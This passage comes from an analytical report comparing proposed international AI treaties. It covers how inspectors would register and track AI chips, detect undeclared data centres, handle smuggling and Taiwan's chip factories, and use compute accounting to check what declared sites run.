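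The comparison to wartime alliances is also imperfect, because Roosevelt and Stalin did not inspect each other's factories and neither doubted that Germany was dangerous. MIRI accepts that critics could say superintelligence is neither a clear nor an external threat, and hopes that the threat will become clearer in time. The missile treaties are a better guide to how rivals would check each other's compliance, though wartime alliances may show why they would join a treaty.

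### What inspectors could see

| Access | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Parties to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators | Continuous on-site checks by the ISIA | Continuous on-site checks, with methods set by the technical body |
| Chip factories | No provision | ISIA monitoring from fabrication to installation | The same, coordinated by the technical body; the council may also limit yearly output |
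| Register of chips | Amount and location of large concentrations | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, updated every 90 days | The same |
| Training code and data | No provision | All code and supervised access to all data, for runs above 10²² FLOP | The same |
| Model checkpoints | No provision | On request, including the final model | The same |
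| Refusing a run | Left to each state | ISIA may refuse; 30 days' silence means consent | The United States or China may refuse; both must consent in writing |
| Pausing a run | Each state must be able to halt one, and must test that it can | ISIA may order a pause | Technical body may order a pause, subject to veto |
| Interviews with researchers | No provision | By ISIA staff | By the United States and China; the home state may oversee them |

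The 2023 treaty requires little more than an inventory of hardware, while both 2025 texts allow outsiders to read a developer's code. They require nearly the same access as each other and differ mainly in who gets it.

The INF Treaty offers a precedent for access to factories. For 13 years, it let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the plants. Missiles are large enough for such checks to work, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to judge from its appearance. They leave the definition of a chip factory, and the methods for monitoring one, to annexes that have not been written.

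### How a monitored run gets approved

Suppose a South Korean company wants to train a model on engineering drawings, using 10²³ FLOP. The run would cost very roughly $100,000 and take about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed. The MIRI draft requires approval before the run starts, because it falls between 10²² FLOP and the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The South Korean government first reports the run to the technical body, along with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff may examine the material at the data centre or through a secure channel. They work under supervision, a log records what they open, and safeguards have to prevent copying. The technical body can ask for more documents, and it can refuse the run solely because the company has withheld too much.

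Developers often adjust a training run while it is under way, for example when the error stops falling. The technical body therefore approves a set of small changes in advance, and the company reports each one it makes.

American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the technical body's list of permitted techniques. Either country's inspectors may demand changes or refuse, and training can't begin until both have approved it in writing. The inspectors may not take away data or storage devices.

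During training, the technical body may ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved partway through. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause. It may also test the finished model.

Approval could easily take longer than the 28 hours of training, since the MIRI draft gives the inspectors no deadline. Under the ISIA treaty, silence for 30 days counts as approval. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but the company's government can appeal against excessive delay to the director-general or the council. Under the MIRI draft, South Korea could raise a dispute, but the council that hears it consists of the two governments whose inspectors caused the delay. Many companies with a $100,000 project would probably give up or stay below 10²² FLOP. MIRI might not mind if they stayed below the threshold, but it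 says it wants to preserve useful, specialised AI.

### Money and staff

All parties would pay for the ISIA, on a scale derived from UN contributions, under which the United States and China already pay the most. Countries could add voluntary payments for safety research and for helping other members use safe AI. Under the MIRI draft, only the members of the Executive Council pay, and they agree the shares between themselves. The budget needs the votes of both the United States and China, so either could block the technical body's funding without leaving the agreement. Both governments would still have their own verification efforts, but smaller countries would lose the only inspectors not employed by a superpower.

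The articles of both texts leave the size of the budget and staff open. For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with some 1,400 cameras, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. One American and one Chinese inspector at every declared AI site would match the US figure. Keeping both on duty around the clock would take about ten people per site, since a week has 168 hours and one person works perhaps 40.

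Those inspectors would have to understand training code, and few people do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. A ban on frontier training would leave some of them looking for work. The technical body could recruit from the companies it inspects, provided it had strict rules about owning shares in them and returning to work for them.

### Trade secrets

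Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. To limit them, they rely on supervised access and activity logs, and cite the IAEA, whose staff are bound to confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. However, the IAEA's inspectors keep secrets from other governments, whereas MIRI's technical body must pass what it learns to two governments, so the South Korean company's code would be open to the home governments of its largest competitors.

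The draft protects finished models better than code or data. One article requires the technical body to share "all information it receives or generates" with both governments. Another prevents parties from gaining access to models they did not train, unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would presumably let the second rule override the first for model checkpoints, but no similar rule covers code or data.

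The whitelist keeps new algorithms out of monitored runs, so there is less to steal. But a company that has kept a method secret since before the treaty would have to either disclose it to get it onto the list or stop using it in large runs. The ISIA's stricter confidentiality would suit companies better, but governments would have to trust the agency's judgement about which runs were innocent. The MIRI draft tries to make that trust unnecessary.

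### Military sites

Armies and intelligence agencies also own clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Both texts from 2025 allow more lenient treatment of sensitive sites. In the MIRI draft, this may mean more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. The council members would negotiate the details with the owners through the technical body.

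Scher and colleagues worry that different treatment could look unfair. The more serious danger is that a state planning to cheat would choose a military site. They list military facilities among the places where foreign intelligence may fail, so inspectors would have the weakest access where satellites and spies are least able to compensate. An order to switch off unverifiable chips wouldn't help, because the United States or China could veto it. Automated monitoring might eventually solve the problem if both sides trusted the instruments. With present methods, the United States and China would have to either admit each other's inspectors to some secret buildings or keep large clusters of AI chips out of those buildings.

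### Taiwan

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most of its production is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Both MIRI-linked texts propose something similar for AI. Taiwan would declare that it accepts the rules and open its sites to routine and challenge inspections.

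The nuclear arrangement shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without anyone settling its legal status, but that doesn't mean Taiwan would admit Chinese officials to TSMC's factories, which hold manufacturing secrets that the United States has spent years keeping from China. Taiwan might accept inspectors from third countries, but China would then have to rely on their reports about the world's most important chip factories. Taiwan would also need an explicit exception from the export rules, because the MIRI draft includes a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to anyone outside a party state.

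### Building up in stages

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes how two wary governments might reach the full agreement. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical path and not a recommendation.

In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders promise in a joint declaration not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. They also rule out some other uses of AI. Both countries begin tracking AI chips, declare some of what they find and start research on verification.

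Stage two adds secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. (The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles this step.) Once a year, each side confidentially tells the other about its most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, abilities, hardware and data centre locations. Neither side has to reveal weights or algorithms. Each also gives advance notice of major training runs and deployments.

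Up to this point, neither government has any right to check what the other declares. That begins to change in stage three, when they negotiate the cap and the other restrictions and try out methods for verifying chip use. The full agreement, with its technical body and inspectors, takes effect in stage four. The last two stages serve the pause's purpose, which is to solve the technical and social problems and then build superintelligence safely.

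Early declarations would be useful even without inspectors, because later inspections could expose a false one. But a slow build-up gives a state time to hide chips, as Scher and colleagues note when discussing how to phase in the rules on chip clusters. The stages also have no dates, and Scher and colleagues warn that verification gets harder as models improve. *If Anyone Builds It* advises against smaller first steps altogether, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. MIRI's governance team has the better political case, since neither government is close to accepting stage four. If AI progresses as fast as MIRI fears, though, someone could train the system the agreement was meant to prevent while the two countries are still exchanging annual disclosures.

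### Sovereignty and concentrated power

Countries outside the council have the clearest grievance, because they would give up large training runs, host American and Chinese inspectors and accept amendments they could not vote on. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that the council can grow. Their proposal also gives countries a strong incentive to join, since only parties may own large clusters of AI chips, though to countries outside the agreement this looks much like coercion.

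Other governments may ask for help with building AI capacity as well as permission to own chips. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank such help first in written consultations before one of the meetings, while most other groups put safety first. The ISIA's voluntary fund would partly meet that demand. In the MIRI draft, the help depends on what the United States and China choose to offer.

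The ISIA avoids the two vetoes, but the United States and China would have to let a majority of other countries set limits on a technology that both regard as vital to their security. Neither has accepted anything comparable for its nuclear weapons.

Plans that rely on national regulators, such as the network of AI safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues would use, also depend on those regulators being able to report on their own governments. China's regulators, courts and large companies all answer in the end to the Communist Party, so a Chinese agency that discovered a secret state project would have no safe way to tell foreigners. Under the MIRI draft, each government still searches for the chips on its own territory, but foreign inspectors watch the search, and the United States gathers its own intelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could sabotage its own search,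 and that watching it may not be enough. China would have similar doubts about American regulators, who answer to a president. Even so, a secret American project would probably be more likely to leak, through the press, Congress or the courts. With equal inspection rights, the United States would therefore be less confident than China that the other side was complying.

An authoritarian government could also use the access powers for repression at home, because it would have an internationally approved reason to gather AI chips into a few supervised buildings, read developers' code and keep lists of researchers. The ISIA treaty suggests monitoring researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. The MIRI draft does not include whereabouts, but it lets the home state oversee researchers' interviews with foreign inspectors. This oversight is meant to prevent misconduct, but it could also allow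 a government minder to sit in on the interviews.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, but argue that an uncontrolled race is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their comparison with a race is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is both near and controllable by its owners. Anyone who expects neither would be accepting a certain increase in state power to prevent a concentration of power they consider doubtful. Multilateral control is also a weak safeguard against abuse by a government, since the technical body checks whether the government is building forbidden AI and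 has no mandate to examine how it treats the people on its lists.

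## Finding existing chips and tracking new ones

Inspectors can't inspect a data centre they don't know exists, so their first job is an inventory. The MIRI draft gives each state 120 days from the agreement's start to locate every covered cluster (any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents) on its territory, gather the chips into declared sites, and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers. The state must then update the register at least every 90 days.

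Two more rules apply between updates. A state must give 14 days' notice before it moves any AI chips, even between two of its own sites. The technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors have witnessed its destruction, and nobody may salvage the parts without permission. Under these rules, if nobody can produce a registered chip, somebody has most likely moved or scrapped it without permission.

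Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and admit monitors, but Scher and colleagues propose moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into bigger facilities, where the owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments could encourage the move with cheap electricity, or buy the chips, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair. Under the draft, every site would also be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, and there would be few enough sites for monitoring to be practical.

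Some plans don't try to find existing chips. One argument for this is that factories produce new chips so fast that the old ones will soon be a small fraction of the total. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Ten thousand H100s can reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, however many other chips are in declared sites. They accept that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stockpile that nobody can replenish would matter most in the treaty's early years.

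### The 120-day deadline

The drafters don't seem to expect states to find every small cluster in 120 days. In an appendix to the draft, they phase the work by cluster size and expect to finish dealing with the smallest covered clusters only in year two. The table below combines that timetable with estimates of power use and appearance from Koopmanschap and Barten and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods.

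| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored by | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | Substation, transmission lines, large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 12 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
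| 100 | About 100 kW | 117 days | Day 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 16 | About 20 kW | 2 years | Year two | Nothing distinctive |

Part of the mismatch comes from the difference between learning of a cluster from its owner and finding one that nobody reported. Under the appendix's timeline, owners are expected to have reported all covered clusters by day 100, and the rest of the two years is for finding any they left out. But Article V of the draft requires states to locate and consolidate every cluster within 120 days, with no exception for small ones. Read literally, that deadline would put most countries with a sizeable computing industry in breach on day 121.

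The other parties would then have to overlook these failures or object to them. If they overlook them, a government caught with a secret cluster of 80 chips can say its police hadn't reached that building yet. If they object, they will spend the treaty's first year accusing each other over university laboratories. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the phases into the article, though longer deadlines would give a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

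Each phase's deadline falls at about the time when the smallest clusters in that group could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so larger clusters in the group could reach it sooner. Sixty H100s need about 195 days, so they could finish a run at the cap well before the appendix's deadline for finding them. This gap affects relatively few chips, because a small number of large data centres hold most of the supply.

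The day 1 target depends on work that governments do beforehand. Scher and colleagues assume that before the agreement starts, states will be monitoring their own clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and foreign intelligence services will have gathered their own information about them. On the first day, domestic officials and foreign inspectors would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips.

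### Checking the registers

Sales records are probably the best check on a register. Inspectors would collect several years of records from chip designers, including NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, and from server manufacturers, and compare the totals with what states have declared. Scher and colleagues think that even classified government projects will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. The method works regardless of a site's size, since even a sale of 100 chips leaves an invoice. But invoices identify the buyer rather than the building where the chips are housed, and inspectors may lose track of the chips if the buyer resells them.

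Data centres also contain specialised equipment other than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that documents from suppliers of this equipment could lead inspectors to undeclared sites, as could news reports and social media posts about construction work.

Satellite images help find large sites, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the building's size at only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A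 site with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container and use a type of air conditioning found in 43% of American commercial buildings.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to find data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but they need permission to fly over the area, which a state hiding data centres is unlikely to give.

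Electricity use can help inspectors find large data centres, but it is a weak clue to small ones. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, unlike an office, and a site with 100,000 H100s needs transmission lines that show up even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all sites with very high consumption, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. These visits are feasible because there are few such sites. At 10 megawatts, the candidates also include cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospitals and ordinary data centres. A 2023 estimate put the number of those data centres at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably missed many in China. Inspectors could still work through that list, but at 100 kilowatts they would face millions of ordinary businesses.

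Power figures also don't show what the computers are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and financial models can look much like AI training, and that nobody has published an estimate of the false-alarm rate. Training doesn't always need a conspicuous amount of power. According to Ansari, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, which averages 150 kilowatts.

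That leaves people. Building and running a data centre takes electricians, cooling engineers, hardware vendors and AI researchers, any of whom might mention it in an interview or report it to a foreign inspector. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of intelligence highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. The MIRI appendix rates how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors:

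| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Somewhat | Not |
| Electricity use | Very | Very | Not | Not |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |

The last row looks optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten expect less information from people about smaller sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention. But Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers could still be effective if a developer split its training over many small clusters. Both may be right, because a project spread over 50 buildings could need as many staff as one in a single hall, with as many chances for someone to talk, while a single cluster of 100 chips might need only a handful of people.

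Scher and colleagues add two methods aimed at illegal trade. The first is sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. These would mostly catch private offenders, probably not a state's own project. The second is surveillance of smuggling networks and repair shops, which could help expose a secret state project that bought chips through them to stay out of the sales records. The appendix rates surveillance as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of 16 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would still have to combine the clues and then ask to visit the building.

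### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out where this search fails. They started with figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They take that as a rough upper bound on how large a hidden cluster could be.

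The bound depends on known owners being honest, because inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The sites Epoch has located hold only 15% of the chips, or about three million. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government with legal powers should do much better. A state planning a secret project could borrow chips from a company whose purchases are entirely public. Inspectors would notice only if they compared those purchases with the chips the company could show them. The serial numbers in the register would therefore matter more than tracing owners.

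Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection gets much worse very quickly. If a state is actively hiding sites, inspectors can't rule out ones of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although those at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. Concealment can weaken most of the physical signs, and there is little public research on how far. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possibility that people have raised, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater sites would be.

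A low cap is much harder to enforce than a high one. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would have to go undetected for more than three years to reach the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, but for just over a day to reach MIRI's. To enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to find clusters a hundred times smaller than those the physical methods reliably detect, or rely on records and informants.

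Koopmanschap and Barten list several weaknesses in their own analysis. The 10,000 figure rests on one piece of open research, by Clymer, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't rule it out at smaller sizes. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in the public literature. The range for concealed sites is very uncertain. The analysis also covers only technical feasibility, so legal, commercial and sovereignty problems could stop inspectors before they reach the technical limits. It doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

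They compared eight proposals and found more attention to monitoring declared chips than to finding undeclared ones. They don't conclude that researchers should switch to detection, since progress there may be harder. More hopefully, they suggest that inspectors might need to find the hidden chips only once. If no new chips can escape tracking after the treaty starts, the hidden stock can't grow, and inspectors can concentrate on chips that existed when it began.

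### From the factory to a declared site

Tracking new chips is easier than finding existing ones because few companies can make them. Production depends on TSMC's factories and on ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins this memory to the logic chip. Scher and colleagues think perhaps two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most of today's AI chips.

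Under the MIRI draft, monitoring starts when a factory fabricates the logic chip or the memory. It continues through testing, packaging, assembly into a server, sale and transport, and ends when someone installs the server in a declared site. These factories also make phone processors, but inspectors could recognise an AI chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. If a factory can't be monitored, it has to stop making AI chips until the technical body is satisfied.

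Koopmanschap and Barten think today's technology is sufficient for this part of the system. In the worst case, governments could halt chip production altogether, which is practical when only a handful of plants exist. Secret factories aren't yet a serious worry, because a plant that can make frontier chips is too big and complex to build covertly. Tracking would still work if the parties lowered the cap, because it follows each chip individually. But theft in transit would become a bigger problem, because a thief would need fewer chips to exceed the lower cap.

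The draft treats factories more strictly than chips. The technical body would normally approve a sale of chips between parties, but a sale of chip-making machines needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues explain that chips wear out within a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many years. They are especially worried that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

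The presumption against sales to countries outside the agreement covers AI chips and the machines that make them. Those countries would also need authorisation for advanced chips that have nothing to do with AI. They could still rent AI chips in a member state through the cloud, under the same monitoring as everyone else, though the draft leaves open a ban on this too. A ban would give them a stronger reason to join, but also to develop their own chips.

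The council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that nobody can stockpile enough to shorten the breakout time. This is the time a state would need to build forbidden AI after abandoning the treaty. The draft would allow for replacements and modest growth. If a chip lasts five years, replacing a stock of 20 million would still take four million new chips a year, enough for 40 clusters of 100,000. A limit on output would slow the growth of breakout capacity, but existing chips already provide plenty of it. Scher and colleagues reserve a complete production ban for a situation in which monitoring fails.

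### Checking where a chip is

After a chip leaves the factory, an inspector may want to confirm its location without travelling to it. In one method, a server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies this quickly can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may have been busy.

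This is precise enough for American export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in, but treaty inspectors need to know which building it is in. An undeclared site 50 kilometres from a declared one adds only half a millisecond to the round trip, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. Inspectors could put a trusted server inside each declared site and require the chips to answer it almost instantly. A fast enough reply would confirm that a registered chip is there, but a chip that failed to reply might be switched off, broken or in another country, so inspectors would still have to go and look.

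NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already does some of this. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use it. NVIDIA presented this as a way to combat smuggling, Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software estimates location from server data and communication delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a percent of the number in Epoch's count. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) that NVIDIA gave no starting date and didn't explain whether the rule covers equipment already in use. The site also cautioned that the tool is neither a built-in GPS tracker nor a remote off-switch.

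No American law requires location checks yet. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and Congress is negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that go abroad. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one of several mechanisms would be enough, so the department could choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move things beforehand, so audits need to be random or at very short notice.

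The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America reported his account in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed the account. Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

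Foster and NVIDIA were discussing smugglers. Even if Foster is right about them, a treaty has to deal with governments, which can take a chip apart in a well-equipped laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect tracking through firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, to work against individuals and small companies but not against a determined state. Current chips would also need an update, which owners can decline to install. Scher and colleagues suggest combining the tracking with essential security fixes, so that owners who refuse one also miss the other.

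Under a treaty, China would have no reason to accept the Chip Security Act or NVIDIA's tool as evidence about American chips, because both serve American export policy. It might also reasonably suspect software that reports to an American company from inside Chinese data centres. The two governments would need a system whose code both could read, and it would have to cover chips in both countries, including Chinese designs as well as NVIDIA's.

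### Smuggling and China's own chips

The United States has restricted exports of NVIDIA's best chips to China since 2022, and the experience suggests how chips might escape an international tracking system. Ansari observes that export controls depend on officials being able to check what happens to a chip after its sale, but give them no way to do so. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The gap between those figures is 900,000 chips, enough to fill 90 sites of 10,000 chips each, which is about the smallest size that satellites can detect.

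Recent cases have not narrowed the range much. Last year investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly disguised shipments of high-performance chips, and this year prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars, the Associated Press reported in *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). American authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, over allegations that it diverted large numbers of chips to Chinese companies. No charges or court filings in that case were public on 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since testified to Congress, but it is still unknown how many advanced chips have reached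 China, EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

Smuggled chips would be a particular problem in the first 120 days. A Chinese company that declared them would hand over serial numbers that could expose its suppliers to prosecution in the United States, so it might well choose not to declare them, even if it had no interest in forbidden training. Paying owners for their chips, as MIRI suggests, would help, but an amnesty for past smuggling would probably help more. Once the treaty was in force, the commercial reason for smuggling would mostly disappear, because China would be a party and could normally buy chips openly.

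Legal sales leave inspectors with better evidence than smuggling does. The Associated Press reports, from records that a House committee released, that the Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100. If the companies deliver them all, the chips would amount to most of the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China, and each would come with an invoice and a named buyer. Critics in Congress object to the sales because the Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military, but a future inspection body could find chips that a military supplier bought openly more easily than smuggled ones.

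Sales records from NVIDIA and production data from TSMC would reveal little about the chips that China makes itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, with Huawei as the best-known designer. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and memory plants, and to past production records that only Chinese companies hold. American intelligence could estimate output from factory equipment and power use, but China might be able to hide as many chips as the estimate's margin of error allows.

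This makes current American export controls awkward for anyone who wants a treaty later. Huang argues that bans push Chinese companies to innovate and become more competitive, while sales would keep them dependent on American technology. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and supporters of the controls would answer that China wants its own chip industry regardless. But if he is even partly right, the controls are shrinking the share of the world's chips that pass through the few companies that tracking depends on, and the longer the parties wait to agree on a treaty, the more they would have to rely on inspection inside China.

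### Graphics cards

A graphics card for video games does much the same arithmetic as a data-centre chip. The MIRI draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written, so it is unclear whether such cards would count. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis, along with ordinary processors, so their estimate of what could stay hidden leaves out a very large number of machines.

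Some of NVIDIA's desktop cards for AI work are at least about a third as fast as its data-centre chips. At a third of an H100 each, 48 of them would reach MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. An animation studio could own that many without any interest in training AI models. Gaming cards are slower and have less memory, with 32 gigabytes on a top card compared with 80 on an H100. A large AI model therefore has to be split over more of them, and they exchange data more slowly.

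The draft asks states to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips and to notice when someone is assembling a cluster. Scher and colleagues apply the monitoring to sales above one H100-equivalent, so most purchases of graphics cards would not be monitored. They decided against registering every chip, partly because they expect few loose ones to remain once states have catalogued the clusters. That expectation seems reasonable for H100s, which individuals rarely own, but less so for desktop cards if the annex counts them.

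Counting graphics cards would bring studios, universities and perhaps some internet cafés under a treaty meant for data centres. Leaving the cards out is tolerable while training a dangerous model on them would be slow and awkward. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, work that takes 48 desktop cards when the treaty begins will take about five two years later.

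## Checking what declared data centres run

Inspectors know from the register how many chips a declared site holds, but the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Reading everything in the chips' memory would show what they are doing, but it would also expose the owner's models, its customers' messages and sometimes military secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes a less intrusive approach called compute accounting. The operator logs what every chip does, inspectors check the log, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

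How much of a site's computing inspectors must account for depends on the cap. An H100 working at half its 8-bit peak performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. One forbidden run would use 0.32% of them, as much as 32 chips working all year, so inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of the site's chip-hours to rule it out. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a forbidden run would take the same site more than three years, so inspectors could rule it out with much rougher accounts.

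### Inspectors, cameras and seals

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and make sure nobody carries a server out. The IAEA already does this kind of work on a large scale. Scher and colleagues note that, besides cameras, the agency has 400 radiation and other sensors around the world and more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment.

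None of this shows what a chip is computing, because a rack looks and sounds much the same whether it is training a model or running one. People and seals are still necessary because most of the other methods rely on equipment that an operator could bypass. For example, a power meter misses any electricity that flows through a second cable run around it. Under the MIRI draft, states would also keep AI chips apart from other computers, since a mixed hall is harder to check, though Scher and colleagues would drop this if it proved too inconvenient.

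### Power, heat and network traffic

In a large training run, thousands of chips work through a step together, exchange their results and start the next step, often for weeks. Power use stays high and the network between the chips is busy. Inference rises and falls with customers' demand, and each small group of chips can work mostly on its own. Meters can pick up these differences without reading any data. States accepted something similar under the START I treaty on nuclear missiles, when each side gave the other almost all the measurements that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play them back.

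Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used data on power, network traffic and how busy the chips were. But the cluster's users had no reason to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises training as something else. Even without deception, 95% is too low for MIRI's cap. If the errors covered 5% of the chip-hours at a site with 10,000 H100s, they could conceal about 16 forbidden runs a year.

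A state could disguise training by running it in short bursts between customers' requests, or by adding useless work to smooth out the power curve. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect it to be difficult to classify a determined government's workloads from power use alone. Temporary access to the code would make this more feasible, because inspectors could then record the power patterns of known tasks on the site's own machines.

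The MIRI draft would also let the technical body limit chips' speed or the precision of their arithmetic. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 or 8 bits, so chips restricted to high precision would still be useful for simulating the climate but slow at training AI.

### Slower links between chips

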